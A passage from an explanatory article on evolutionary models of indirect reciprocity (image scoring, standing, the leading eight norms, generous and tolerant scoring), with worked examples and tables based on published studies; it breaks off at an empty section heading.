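Cooperators, defectors and discriminators all receive the same help from cooperators and from discriminators who don't know the recipient's score. They differ only in the cost of the help they give and in how much they receive from informed discriminators, and both are proportional to how often they try to help. Cooperators always try, defectors never do, and discriminators try a fraction F of the time.

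In the first round nobody has a record, so a player's earlier conduct affects the help received only in later rounds. Averaged over a whole life, this multiplies the reward for helping by w. Cooperators' lead over defectors is then

(1 − ε) × (wbqz(1 − ε) − c)

per round, and discriminators' lead over defectors is exactly F times as large.

Without failures or defectors, F is 1 and only drift changes the shares of cooperators and discriminators. With failures, there are always some bad scores, so F is below 1, and cooperators do better than discriminators whenever they do better than defectors.

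The table shows the effect for b = 4, c = 1, w = 0.9, q = 0.8 and ε = 0.05. The population consists of discriminators and unconditional cooperators, and the leads are over a single defector who joins it.

| Discriminators | Chance that a discriminator tries to help | Cooperators' lead per round | Discriminators' lead per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 1.65 | 1.37 |
| 80% | 90% | 1.13 | 1.01 |
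| 60% | 93% | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 37% | 94% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 95% | −0.43 | −0.41 |

Discriminators therefore decline until the lead is zero, at

z = c/(wbq(1 − ε)) = 1/(0.9 × 4 × 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.37.

When discriminators make up less than 37% of the population, they earn more than cooperators, because helping does not repay its cost and discriminators help less often. Without defectors, selection would therefore hold the population at 37% discriminators and 63% cooperators.

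This is also the share of discriminators below which defectors can spread. Failures hardly change that threshold, which would be 35% without them. But with failures, selection pushes the population towards the threshold, whereas without them the population could reach it only by drift. At 80% discriminators, cooperators earn about 4% more over a lifetime than discriminators, which is enough for selection to outweigh chance even in a group of 100.

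### Balanced on the edge

When discriminators make up 37% of the population, all three strategies earn the same, as they do along the line of resting points in the error-free model. Brandt and Sigmund show that only part of the line is stable.

Which part a population is on depends on the ratio of cooperators to defectors. Above the line, the discriminators' share falls if they help less often than the average player who ignores scores, and rises if they help more often. The two are equal when cooperators make up

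(1 − q)/(1 − q(1 − ε))

of the players who ignore scores. With the values above this is 0.2/0.24, or five cooperators for every defector.

If there are more than five cooperators per defector, a chance rise or a small fall in the share of discriminators corrects itself. After a fall, discriminators lose less than cooperators and so recover their share, although defectors become slightly more common. If there are fewer than five, a small fall eliminates both helping strategies. On the line, the boundary lies at about 11% defectors.

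Nothing pulls the population back when chance moves it along the stable part of the line, and each small move towards more defectors brings it nearer to the unstable part. Sigmund concludes that a highly cooperative population can last for some time in this model, but random shocks will eventually lead everyone to defect.

It takes fewer tit-for-tat players than discriminators to keep defectors from winning. With the same values of b, c, w and ε, Brandt and Sigmund's formulas give closed loops around a mixture of 49% unconditional cooperators, 22% defectors and 29% tit-for-tat players. Defectors win only if the tit-for-tat players fall below about 6%. Discriminators who know every score, as tit-for-tat players know their partner's last act, need to stay above 29%. Shocks can still move a population with tit-for-tat players from loop to loop until defectors win.

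### Why theorists disagreed

Panchanathan and Boyd concluded that indirect reciprocity cannot be based on image scoring when there are errors. In the same year, however, Michael Fishman studied what he called imperfect individuals, who sometimes lack the means to help, and found a stable mixture of discriminators and unconditional cooperators that defectors could not invade.

Both were right about their own models, but Panchanathan and Boyd assumed a constant chance of another round, while Fishman assumed a fixed number of rounds. In *The Logic of Reprobation*, Brandt and Sigmund (2004) also found that the outcome for scoring can depend on how the number of rounds varies between players. If that number follows a Poisson distribution, as it does when players meet by chance over lives of a fixed length, the result is a stable mixture like Fishman's.

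The last round explains the difference. In these models all players start together with clean records, and bad scores accumulate over time, so discriminators refuse help more often in later rounds. If the number of rounds is fixed, a disproportionate share of these refusals comes in the last round, when a good score is no longer useful. Discriminators can therefore do as well as cooperators in a population mix where defectors, who refuse in every round, do worse than both.

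With a constant chance of another round, a player loses no less by refusing late than by refusing early, so all three strategies tie at the same share. A Poisson-distributed number of rounds gives results similar to a fixed number, because a player who has already had many meetings can expect fewer to follow.

How much protection this gives depends on how long players live. The shares below are calculated for both cases with b = 4, c = 1, q = 0.8 and ε = 0.05.

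| Rounds per life (average) | Defectors can spread below | Mixture with a constant chance of another round | Mixture with a fixed number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49.3% | 49.3% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 43.9% | 43.9% | 54.5% |
| 5 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 45.9% |
| 10 | 36.5% | 36.5% | 37.2% |

With three rounds, a defector who enters the stable mixture earns about a quarter less than the cooperators, and defectors could spread only if discriminators lost almost half their number. With ten rounds, the defector earns only 0.6% less, and defectors could spread if the number of discriminators fell by less than one player in a group of 100. Drift can cause a fall that small in a single generation. Fishman's mixture therefore protects well against defectors in short games of fixed length, but does little in long ones unless the population is very large.

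Brandt and Sigmund's 2004 paper also reports extensive simulations in which each player keeps a personal list of everyone else's image. Image scoring sustained cooperation in these simulations despite errors, although a rule that excuses justified refusals did better by most standards.

### Knowledge that grows with age

In *Indirect reciprocity, image-scoring and moral hazard*, Brandt and Sigmund (2005) considered both assumptions about the length of life unrealistic, because people join a population at different times.

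Staggered entry removes Fishman's protection. A donor now meets recipients of all ages, so the share with bad scores stays the same throughout her life. Discriminators then refuse to help as often in early rounds as in late ones. Their lead over defectors is a fixed fraction F of cooperators' lead, however the number of rounds varies, so whenever cooperators and discriminators do equally well, defectors do too. Brandt and Sigmund found that this tie persists if the strategies have different error rates, if discriminators distrust strangers, or if discriminators with a bad score help everyone.

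Brandt and Sigmund address this problem by letting players learn more about others as they age. Mojdeh Mohtashemi and Lik Mui had proposed a specific mechanism, in which a person who receives help also gains the donor's acquaintances. Brandt and Sigmund assume only that the chance qₙ of knowing a recipient's score rises with a player's age n. Young discriminators help almost everyone because they know few scores, while old ones recognise and refuse more people with bad scores.

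Suppose that everyone lives for ten rounds and knows 10% of all scores in the first round, 20% in the second, and so on up to 100% in the tenth, for an average of 55%. A population of cooperators and discriminators then settles at 58% discriminators. Defectors can spread only when discriminators make up less than 53%, and a lone defector in this population earns about 3% less than the others. If everyone instead knew 55% of scores at every age, the population would settle at 53% discriminators, exactly at the same threshold.

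The cause is again the timing of refusals, since discriminators know most in the final round, when refusing can't reduce the help they get later. Growing knowledge is not enough by itself. Brandt and Sigmund say that a mixture safe from defectors exists if players know enough on average and are sufficiently likely to live beyond the first round. But with a constant chance w of another round, their own formulas give a mixture at c/(wbq(1 − ε)), where q is now the average knowledge. This is the same tie as before, and it holds for every w. If an act of help is worth the same at every age, it doesn't matter that discriminators refuse more people when they are old.

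The remedy therefore works only if players know more and have less time ahead of them as they age. Both are plausible for people, whose chance of dying rises in later life. But the gap of five percentage points in the example is only about the size of one generation's drift in a group of 100, so it protects only much larger populations.

Brandt and Sigmund point out that the reverse arrangement works too. If discriminators refuse strangers and know fewer people as they age, they also refuse more often late in life. Either way, the model is consistent with the proverb that people become more tight-fisted with age.

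### People who cannot afford to help

Some people never help because they are too young, ill or poor. Lotem, Fishman and Stone (1999), in *Evolution of cooperation between individuals*, called them phenotypic defectors. Their behaviour comes from their condition, so they occur among players of every strategy and selection cannot remove them. Lotem and colleagues argued that they can make cooperation last by giving discriminators a steady advantage over unconditional cooperators, who waste help on these defectors.

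In the two-round model with full trust and full knowledge, discriminators earn more than unconditional cooperators only when there are defectors to refuse. If a tenth of the population can never help, discriminators who are able to help always earn at least 0.1 more, so selection removes the unconditional cooperators and drift no longer lets defectors invade.

The advantage depends on refusals doing little harm to the refuser, as in the last of two rounds, or when the refuser has a high score on the long scale of the 1998 simulation. With two scores and a constant chance of another round, refusing someone who cannot help damages a discriminator's record as much as any other refusal. Unconditional cooperators then gain on discriminators, just as they do when help sometimes fails by accident. With b = 4, c = 1, w = 0.9, q = 0.8, no accidents and a tenth of people unable to help, discriminators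 decline to 39%, again the level at which defectors can start to spread.

In Fishman's version, people lack the means to help only some of the time. This has the same mathematical effect as an execution error, and a person who is short of money in one round can restore a good score in the next. Someone who can never help cannot do this, and in the mixture with 39% discriminators, donors who could help refuse them 31% of the time, as often as they refuse a defector.

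## Judging the reason for a refusal: standing and the leading eight

Under image scoring, a discriminator who refuses a defector gets the same bad score as the defector. Observers can tell the two apart if they consider whom each refused. Under Sugden's idea of standing, observers do this, and theorists have since examined every rule of this kind.

### What observers take into account

Image scoring is a first-order rule. Under a second-order rule, observers consider the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's act, and under a third-order rule they also consider the donor's own earlier reputation.

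Suppose Ann has a good reputation and meets Ben, who has a bad one. The table shows what observers think of her afterwards under four rules.

| Rule | Observers consider | If Ann refuses Ben | If Ann helps Ben | Ann's gain from helping Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | the act | bad | good | 2.27 |
| Simple standing | the act, Ben's reputation | good | good | −1 |
| Stern judging | the act, Ben's reputation | good | bad | −4.27 |
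| Staying | the act, both reputations | stays good | stays good | −1 |

Under all four rules, Ann gets a good reputation if she helps Carol, whose own reputation is good, and a bad one if she refuses. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, proposed a rule called staying, in which observers ignore how a donor treats a recipient with a bad reputation and keep their earlier opinion of the donor.

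### Why discriminators gain

The last column uses the earlier values b = 4, c = 1 and w = 0.9. With these values, a good reputation is worth 3.27 to Ann among discriminators who nearly all have good reputations. Under image scoring she should therefore help Ben. Under simple standing she keeps her good reputation either way, so her payoff is 1 higher if she refuses. Under stern judging she would lose both 1 in payoff and her good reputation by helping him.

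She still gains 2.27 by helping Carol under every rule. Under the last three rules, Ann therefore does strictly better by helping Carol and refusing Ben, which is what a discriminator does.

Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, reduce this to two inequalities for first- and second-order rules. They assume that the game goes on indefinitely, which makes a good reputation worth exactly b. Let D₁ be the amount by which helping a good recipient, instead of refusing, raises the donor's chance of a good reputation, and D₂ the same amount for a bad recipient. Discriminating is the best choice if

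D₁ × b > c and D₂ × b < c.

Under image scoring, D₁ and D₂ are equal, so the two conditions cannot both hold. Without errors, D₂ is 0 under simple standing and −1 under stern judging, and both conditions hold whenever b is larger than c.

Leimar and Hammerstein also found in simulations that standing can be evolutionarily stable, and that it usually beats image scoring even when it is not stable. Panchanathan and Boyd then proved in *A tale of two defectors* that standing is stable when players make errors.

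Errors even help standing resist drift. Suppose all players are discriminators who know every reputation, each is a donor once and a recipient once per round, and 5% of attempts to help fail. Unlike image scoring, standing keeps a failure from starting a chain of refusals, because the player who refuses the unlucky donor keeps a good reputation. Only donors whose last attempt failed have a bad reputation, about 4.8% of players at any time.

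A rare unconditional cooperator in this population helps those 4.8% too. Under simple standing, this does not improve her reputation, so she earns about 0.045 less per round than the discriminators, who earn 2.71. Under stern judging, she earns about 0.22 less, because helping someone with a bad reputation often gives her one too. If no attempt to help ever failed, both strategies would earn the same, and unconditional cooperators could spread by drift here too.

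### The search for all stable rules

Standing and stern judging are only two of many possible rules. In *How should we define goodness?* (2004), Ohtsuki and Iwasa set out to examine them all. An observer can face eight situations, since the donor is good or bad, the recipient is good or bad, and the donor helps or refuses. A rule assigns the donor a new reputation, good or bad, in each situation, which gives 2⁸ = 256 rules. A donor's behaviour can depend on both reputations, which gives 2⁴ = 16 ways to act and so 4,096 combinations of rule and behaviour.

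Ohtsuki and Iwasa paired rules for judging players with rules for acting on those judgments. They looked for pairs that lead to almost complete cooperation when errors are rare and that no other action rule can invade. They found eight, which they called the leading eight.

The leading eight norms give the same result in five of the eight situations. A donor who helps a good recipient is judged good and one who refuses a good recipient is judged bad, whatever the donor's earlier reputation. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. The norms differ on the other three situations, and each of the eight possible combinations of judgments belongs to one norm.

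| Rule | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | good | good | bad |
| L2, consistent standing | bad | good | bad |
| L3, simple standing | good | good | good |
| L4 | good | bad | good |
| L5 | bad | good | good |
| L6, stern judging | bad | bad | good |
| L7, staying | good | bad | bad |
| L8, judging | bad | bad | bad |

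Players help good recipients and refuse bad ones, except that under L1 and L2 a bad donor also helps a bad recipient, because refusing would leave the donor's reputation bad.

Image scoring gives the same judgement as L1, one of the leading eight, in seven of the eight situations. The two rules differ only when a good donor refuses to help a bad recipient, but that difference is enough to make image scoring unstable while L1 is stable.

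Sixteen further combinations are stable if b is more than twice c. Under these, a bad donor regains a good reputation by refusing a good recipient. A player who loses a good reputation therefore misses one benefit b but saves c on the next turn as donor, for a net loss of only b − c. That loss must exceed the c a player saves by refusing in the first place.

Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta (2013) point out two limits of the search. The whole population shares one opinion of each player, and the rivals differ in how they act but not in how they judge. The second limit follows from the first, since a rare player with unusual judgements cannot change an opinion that everyone shares.

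### How much error the rules can bear

Glynatsi and colleagues worked out when each of the eight remains stable if errors are common. Let m be the chance that observers assign the opposite reputation to the one the rule prescribes, and s the chance that they take a refusal for help. Attempts to help fail with probability ε, as before. Simple standing and stern judging are then stable under the same condition:

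b/c > 1/((1 − 2m)(1 − ε)(1 − s)).

If all three error rates are 10%, b must be at least 1.54 times c. With b = 4 and c = 1, both rules are stable until each error rate reaches about 27%.

This condition cannot explain why stern judging was the most successful of the eight in many earlier simulations. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that the reason is that rivals lose more under stern judging. They compared each rule with all 15 other ways of acting and found that these lost more on average under stern judging, as in the example of the unconditional cooperator above.

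The staying norm is stable over the widest range of error rates. Under this norm, a donor's reputation doesn't change when the recipient is bad, so players who lose a good reputation take longer to regain it and have more reason to keep it.

### Returning from defection

A rule can protect a cooperative population without helping cooperation to begin. Sasaki and colleagues found that if players have very long lives and share all opinions, discriminators must make up more than c/b of the population to displace defectors. This threshold is the same under image scoring, simple standing, stern judging and shunning, a stricter rule under which anyone who meets a bad recipient becomes bad, whatever they do.

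If b = 4 and c = 1, and if 5% of attempts to help fail and 1% of reputations are assigned wrongly, these four rules require about 27% discriminators. The staying rule requires about 0.4%, so two discriminators in a group of 100 would be enough.

The other rules fail in two ways when most players defect. Image scoring and shunning give discriminators bad reputations for refusing defectors, so discriminators stop helping one another. Simple standing and stern judging give defectors good reputations for refusing other defectors, so discriminators help them. Staying avoids both problems because observers ignore encounters with bad recipients. Discriminators keep helping the few players who deserve it, which makes the return from defection to cooperation, the difficult half of the 1998 cycle, easy.

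### Image scoring with three levels

Tanabe and colleagues kept image scoring and added a third reputation, neutral, between good and bad. Helping moves a donor up one level and refusing moves them down one. In their model, 2% of attempts to help fail, observers make the wrong assessment 2% of the time, and everyone shares the same opinions. They tested all eight strategies for treating good, neutral and bad recipients, both singly and in pairs of strategies, and found that cooperation under image scoring was stable at almost any ratio of benefit to cost above 2.

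| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Stable population |
|---|---|
| 1.9 to 8.2 | Generous discriminators, and players who refuse only neutral recipients |
| 8.2 to 12.5 | Generous discriminators only |
| above 12.5 | Generous discriminators and unconditional cooperators |

Generous discriminators help good and neutral recipients and refuse bad ones. In all three populations, donors help more than 94% of the time.

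With a third level, a good player who refuses a defector becomes neutral, still receives help, and becomes good again by helping the next recipient. Defectors refuse repeatedly and become bad. A player loses help over a justified refusal only if another bad mark comes just before or just after it. Errors produce a bad mark in about 4% of decisions, so this happens about 8% of the time, and the average loss is about 0.08b. This is less than the c saved by refusing as long as b/c is below about 12.5, the ratio at which unconditional cooperators begin to appear.

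Leimar and Hammerstein's own-score players can exploit the buffer. They refuse when their reputation is good and help when it is neutral, so they always receive help but give it only half the time. They invade all three populations. Tanabe and colleagues could keep them out by making a good player who refuses fall straight to bad with probability one half.

This does not overturn Leimar and Hammerstein's argument, which holds for any number of levels. Some strategy that ignores the recipient must do at least as well as any discriminator. Tanabe and colleagues tested only one strategy that looks at the donor's own reputation, so they showed stability only against the rivals they tested.

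### When opinions differ

The leading eight depend on a shared opinion of each player. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, removed this assumption. In their simulations, each of 50 players kept a private list of who was good and who was bad. Bystanders saw each act with probability 0.9, and anyone who learned of it mistook help for refusal, or refusal for help, 5% of the time.

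Players could follow one of the eight rules, always help, or always refuse, with b = 5 and c = 1. They usually imitated others who earned more, and very rarely tried a strategy at random. The table gives each strategy's average share over the long run.

| Rule available | Players following it | Unconditional cooperators | Unconditional defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | 30.0% | 4.3% | 65.8% |
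| L2, consistent standing | 89.1% | 0.3% | 10.6% |
| L3, simple standing | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| L4 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| L5 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| L6, stern judging | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| L7, staying | 24.4% | 5.5% | 70.1% |
| L8, judging | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |

Five of the leading eight rules produced almost no cooperation. Under L3 to L6, a bad player who refuses to help another bad player becomes good, so defectors can improve their reputations by refusing one another. In a population with equal numbers of rule-followers, unconditional cooperators and defectors, the rule-followers considered 31% to 50% of the defectors good. Under L8, rule-followers came to consider everyone bad and never helped, so they earned the same as defectors and the two were equally common.

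With L1 and L7, the population cycled as in Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 model, with rule-followers in place of discriminators. The population stayed longest in the defecting phase, so defectors made up about two thirds of it on average.

Only L2 did well, and even then the average rate of helping rarely exceeded 65%. A population that follows L2 always recovers from a single disagreement, but slowly enough for new errors to arise. Hilbe and colleagues also found that L2 may lose to rivals that differ from it in a single judgement or act. The three-strategy simulations left out these rivals.

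### How one disagreement becomes many

Stern judging, one of the best rules when opinions are shared, is one of the worst when they are private. Suppose Ann thinks Ben is good, Carol thinks he is bad, and both see Dan help Ben. Ann now thinks well of Dan, and Carol thinks badly of him. If Dan had refused, their opinions would be reversed. Either way they disagree about Dan, and they will then disagree about anyone they see help or refuse him.

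Old disagreements thus carry over in full, while mistakes in perception add new ones. If Ann and Carol observe every act and each misperceives 5% of them, they disagree about 9.5% of players after one round and about a third after five. Eventually they disagree about half, as often as if they had judged at random.

Simple standing does better because Ann and Carol disagree about Dan only if he refuses to help. They use their opinions of Ben to decide whether a refusal is excusable, so disagreement about Ben can spread to Dan. Under image scoring their opinions of Ben do not matter, so they disagree about Dan only when one of them misperceived his act, and their disagreement stays at 9.5%.

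### Bringing opinions into line

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, explain these results by how much players' opinions agree. If Ann cannot infer Carol's opinion of Ben from her own, she cannot know whether Carol would excuse her for refusing him. To Carol, Ann seems to help some people and refuse others at random. Ann then does best to treat everyone alike, so no rule that makes players help selectively is evolutionarily stable. Leimar and Hammerstein's objection therefore also applies to the rules that were meant to answer it.

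Donors regain the incentive to refuse bad players if observers agree enough about who is bad. How much agreement is needed depends on the rule. Under simple standing with b = 4 and c = 1, Ann should refuse Ben only if the chance that an observer thinks well of him is below one in four. Otherwise she loses more in reputation than she saves by not helping.

If everyone sees every act and errors are rare, half of all bad opinions are errors by a single observer about someone the others think good. The other half concern donors who acted on such an error, refused a person with a good reputation, and lost their own with almost everybody. So when Ann thinks badly of Ben, another observer thinks well of him about half the time, and refusing him loses her 0.5 × 4 = 2 on average to save 1.

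Simple standing is therefore stable in this setting only if b is less than about twice c. Stern judging is not stable at any ratio of b to c, because opinions under it are no better than random even when everyone observes every interaction.

Gossip can bring players' opinions closer together. In Murase and Hilbe's model, players first observe separately and then adopt opinions from one another. With b = 4, c = 1 and 2% of reputations wrongly assigned, stern judging becomes stable once gossip removes about 13% of disagreements. Players then still help only 57% of the time, because many opinions remain wrong. Gossip has to remove more than half of disagreements for players to help 90% of the time.

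Murase and Hilbe tested rivals who act differently but not rivals who judge differently, so agreement is necessary for stability but may not be sufficient. They also note that simple standing may survive in a stable mixture with unconditional cooperators when opinions are independent.

A finer scale of reputations is another remedy. In work led by Laura Schmid, four of the rules recovered from disagreements more often and faster when players used several grades instead of two (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation*). A good player's reputation can then withstand some mistakes by others, as in the model with three levels. Too many grades did not help, and Schmid (2021) found in her thesis that adding generosity to the leading eight did not either.

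### Careless judges

These models give everyone the same error rate. Le and Baek (2025), in *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, simulated 100 players whose probability of assigning the wrong reputation ranged from almost zero to one half. They asked whether more error-prone players earn less under each of the leading eight.

Judging (L8) penalised carelessness most. Careful players under this rule regard most others as bad and rarely help. Careless players mistakenly regard more people as good and help them, but receive hardly any more help themselves. Simple standing supported more cooperation but did not penalise carelessness heavily.

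Under L8, players who judge others carelessly do worse because they help too often. Le and Baek see this protection of accurate judgement as a possible strength of L8, which earlier work had dismissed, but there is little cooperation in a population that follows the rule.

### What the extra information costs

An observer who uses image scoring needs to see only one act. With any of the leading eight, the observer must also know the recipient's reputation, and six of them also require knowing the donor's earlier reputation, as Sasaki and colleagues point out. The recipient's reputation depends on how he treated somebody else and on that person's reputation.

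Discriminating is worthwhile only if keeping track of reputations costs less than the payoff it gains. In the example where 5% of help fails, a discriminator under simple standing earns only 0.045 more per round than an unconditional cooperator, who needs no information about anyone. If tracking reputations costs more than that, about a twentieth of the cost of helping once, unconditional cooperators do better and can make it possible for defectors to spread. Under stern judging the limit is about 0.22, but only if everyone agrees on each player's reputation.

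Staying reduces the effort of judging, because observers need not judge encounters with bad recipients. Sasaki and colleagues argue that this also eases the problem of players who rely on other people's judgements without contributing to them. Gossip brings opinions into agreement but makes it easier to leave the judging to others.

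## Forgiving scorers: generosity and tolerance

Because the leading eight require so much information, some theorists have returned to image scoring and changed how players respond to a refusal. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, proposed generous scoring, a strategy in which players always help recipients with a good score and help those with a bad score with probability g.

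### Help that exactly pays for itself

Suppose everyone else uses generous scoring, lives are long, and each player is a donor once and a recipient once per round. If Ann helps, the next donor she meets will certainly help her. If she refuses, the next donor will help her with probability g. Helping therefore raises the benefit she can expect by b(1 − g) and costs her c. The two are equal if

g = 1 − c/b.

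With b = 4 and c = 1, g is 0.75, so generous scorers refuse one bad recipient in four. An act of help then brings Ann 4 × 0.25 = 1 in later help, equal to its cost, so her payoff no longer depends on whom she helps or how often.

| Ann among generous scorers | Pays per round | Receives per round | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| always helps | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| helps half the time | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| never helps | 0 | 3 | 3 |

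Leimar and Hammerstein objected that discriminators lose by refusing to help defectors. Generous scorers neither lose nor gain by refusing, because the later help they forgo is worth exactly what they save. If g were 0.5, an act of help would bring Ann 2, and she should help everyone. If g were 0.9, it would bring her only 0.4, and she should help no one.

### Errors, short lives and generous tit for tat

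In the full model, two of n players meet in each round, and both decide at the same time whether to help. The others watch, and each of them misreads each act with probability ε. Every player keeps a private opinion of everyone else, good or bad. Schmid and colleagues write δ for the chance that two players who have just met will meet again, and the right amount of forgiveness is then

g = 1 − (1 + (n − 2)δ) / (1 + (n − 2)(1 − 2ε)) × c/(δb).

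The formula becomes much simpler if w is again the chance that a player has another round. In a large population it is almost exactly

g = 1 − c/(wb(1 − 2ε)).

The terms w and 1 − 2ε both reduce the value of helping. Ann gets nothing back if no further round follows. Observers recognise an act of help with probability 1 − ε and mistake a refusal for help with probability ε, so helping raises her chance of seeming helpful by only 1 − 2ε. With w = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, g falls from 0.75 to 0.69. Players must forgive less when further rounds are less likely or reputations are less reliable.

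Generous tit for tat is the corresponding strategy for direct reciprocity. Its users help a partner who helped them last time, and forgive a partner who refused them with probability

g = 1 − c/(δb).

The formula for generous tit for tat has δ in place of w because only the same partner can return the help. In a population of 50 whose members play ten rounds on average, two players who have just met will meet again with a probability of about 0.16. When b = 4 and c = 1, generous tit for tat needs this probability to be above 0.25, which requires an average of about 17 rounds per player. Generous scoring works with any w above 0.25 if there are no errors, which corresponds to an average of about 1.3 rounds.

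Direct reciprocity has the advantage when information about third parties is poor. If players never misread what happens to themselves, as Schmid and colleagues assume, generous tit for tat is easier to sustain when observers misread more than (1 − c/b)/2 of other people's acts, which is 37.5% when c/b = 1/4. This advantage disappears if players misread their own encounters just as often. Schmid and colleagues also proved that relying partly on each kind of information doesn't make cooperation possible where neither strategy can sustain it alone.

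### What a tie can guarantee

The searches for stable norms compared each norm with a limited set of rivals. The result for generous scoring is broader. No single rival can do better against it, however much the rival remembers, because a player facing generous scorers gets the same payoff whatever they do.

But this guarantee covers only one deviator at a time. Suppose generous scorers with g = 0.75 make up a share z of the population, and the rest ignore scores. Helping then brings the helper 4 × 0.25 × z, which is less than its cost of 1 whenever z is below 1. If five players in 100 are unconditional cooperators, a defector earns 3.05 while the others earn 3. If five in 100 are defectors, they earn 2.85 and the generous scorers 2.80. Selection therefore favours defectors once drift has introduced a few players who ignore scores.

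Less forgiving scorers keep a margin of safety against defectors, but errors then harm their reputations more. The figures in the table are for b = 4, c = 1, long lives, full knowledge, and a 5% failure rate for attempts to help.

| Chance of helping a bad recipient (g) | Players with a bad score if all are scorers | Scorers needed to keep defectors out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 17% | 35% |
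| 0.5 | 10% | 53% |
| 0.7 | 7% | 88% |

Even a little forgiveness limits the chains of refusals that ruin the scores of strict discriminators, but it doesn't make the population stable. At g = 0.5, players gain more from helping than it costs them, so those who help more often do better, and both unconditional cooperators and more forgiving scorers spread. They keep spreading until the population forgives so often that players gain barely more from helping than it costs them.

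The mixture of discriminators and unconditional cooperators in Brandt and Sigmund's model with errors is balanced in the same way. If a quarter of the population never helps bad recipients and three quarters always do, a bad recipient gets help 75% of the time, just as if everyone were a generous scorer with g = 0.75. If chance raises average forgiveness slightly, selection favours anyone who helps less. Stricter scorers benefit, which would restore the balance, but defectors gain the most.

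### Which strategies evolve

A population may never reach an equilibrium, so Schmid and colleagues also simulated learning in populations of 50 with b = 5 and c = 1. Players usually imitated others who earned more, and occasionally tried a random strategy, with random chances of helping a stranger, someone who had helped and someone who had refused. When such trials were rare, populations spent most of their time near one of two kinds of strategy, either nearly always refusing or helping those who had helped and forgiving some refusals.

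In simulations that allowed only one kind of reciprocity, indirect reciprocity produced more cooperation than direct reciprocity when pairs met only a few times, but less when they met many times, even if observers made no mistakes. Unlike tit-for-tat players, scorers lose later help when they refuse to help defectors, as in the two-score model.

The payoff formulas for large populations with rare errors show the size of this effect. If helpers forgive a quarter of refusals, with b = 4 and c = 1, those who use direct reciprocity need to make up 56% of the population to do better than defectors when pairs meet again with probability 0.5. They need only 11% when pairs meet again almost indefinitely. Helpers who use scores need 33% in both cases. Scores let others learn of a refusal at once, which limits what defectors earn in short games, but in long games all of a defector's victims learn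 this from their own experience.

Under indirect reciprocity, cooperation declined quickly once there was more than about one random change of strategy per generation, whereas under direct reciprocity it hardly declined. Scorers earn well only when most of the others are scorers too, and frequent random changes prevent any strategy from reaching such a majority.

When players could choose between the two kinds of reciprocity, they used scores if pairs met a moderate number of times and information was reliable, and their own experience if pairs met often and information was noisy. Generous scoring made cooperation common in these simulations but not permanent, and the amount of cooperation also depended on the strength of selection. In one setting with reliable information, players cooperated 53% of the time under weak selection, 77% under stronger selection and 62% under very strong selection.

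### Tolerating a single refusal

Generous scorers forgive refusals at random. In *Learning to cooperate via indirect reciprocity* (2011), the economist Ulrich Berger proposed a fixed rule, tolerant scoring, under which observers overlook a single refusal. He showed that this rule can lead to stable cooperation even though observers look only at the donor's own acts.

Berger and Grüne (2016), in *On the stability of cooperation under indirect reciprocity with first-order information*, studied a more general model in which a donor sees a random sample of the recipient's past acts and helps if it contains no more than a certain number of refusals. A donor who means to help fails with probability ε. If the donor sees only one act, this is the two-score model with errors, and helping dies out. If the donor sees two or more acts, errors can make cooperation evolutionarily stable.

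The simplest case is a sample of two, with players who tolerate one refusal. They refuse only if both acts were refusals. If everyone helps in a share p of encounters, this happens with probability (1 − p)², so p must satisfy

p = (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − p)²).

The cooperative solution is p = 2 − 1/(1 − ε). If 10% of attempts fail, players help in 88.9% of encounters, close to the 90% that unconditional cooperators would reach. The table shows what a lone player earns per round in this population with b = 4 and c = 1.

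| Lone player | Helps | Receives help | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tries to help | 90.0% | 89.1% | 2.664 |
| Tolerates one refusal, like everyone else | 88.9% | 88.9% | 2.667 |
| Tolerates no refusals | 71.1% | 82.5% | 2.588 |
| Never helps | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Among generous scorers, each additional act of help brings the same reward, so no rate of helping is better than another. Among tolerant scorers, that reward shrinks as players help more. A player who helps most of the time gains little by helping more, but one who helps much less often will soon show two refusals in a sample. This creates a best rate of helping, and tolerant players can be close enough to it to outperform both stricter and more generous players.

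How close they are depends on the error rate. With samples of two, Berger and Grüne's condition for stability reduces to

2ε − ε² < c/b < 4ε(1 − ε).

With b = 4 and c = 1, a population of tolerant players is stable only if between 6.7% and 13.4% of attempts to help fail. If fewer fail, players who tolerate no refusals do better and spread, although a population of only these players ends in complete defection. If more fail, up to half, the stable outcome is a mixture of tolerant players and unconditional cooperators. Longer samples allow more degrees of tolerance, each stable for a different range of costs and error rates. Berger and Grüne found that mixtures of neighbouring degrees are stable in the gaps between these ranges.

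This improves only slightly on the two-score model, where errors undermine discriminators. In the example, tolerant players earn just 0.003 more per round than an unconditional cooperator, or about 0.1%, and in a group of 100, chance easily outweighs that. Berger and Grüne add that cooperation survives small costs of observing others, whereas Suzuki and Kimura showed in 2013 that arbitrarily small costs of building or spreading reputations can ruin cooperation under the more complex norms. In the example, however, the cost of observing would have to stay below 0.003 per round.

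Leimar and Hammerstein's objection still holds, because a player who ignores the recipient's record and helps at random in 88.9% of encounters earns as much as the tolerant players and can spread by drift. Berger and Grüne exclude such players from their model. They cite Heller and Mohlin's proof that defection is the only stable outcome if all strategies are possible and players see only each other's past acts.

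### Forgiveness among the leading eight

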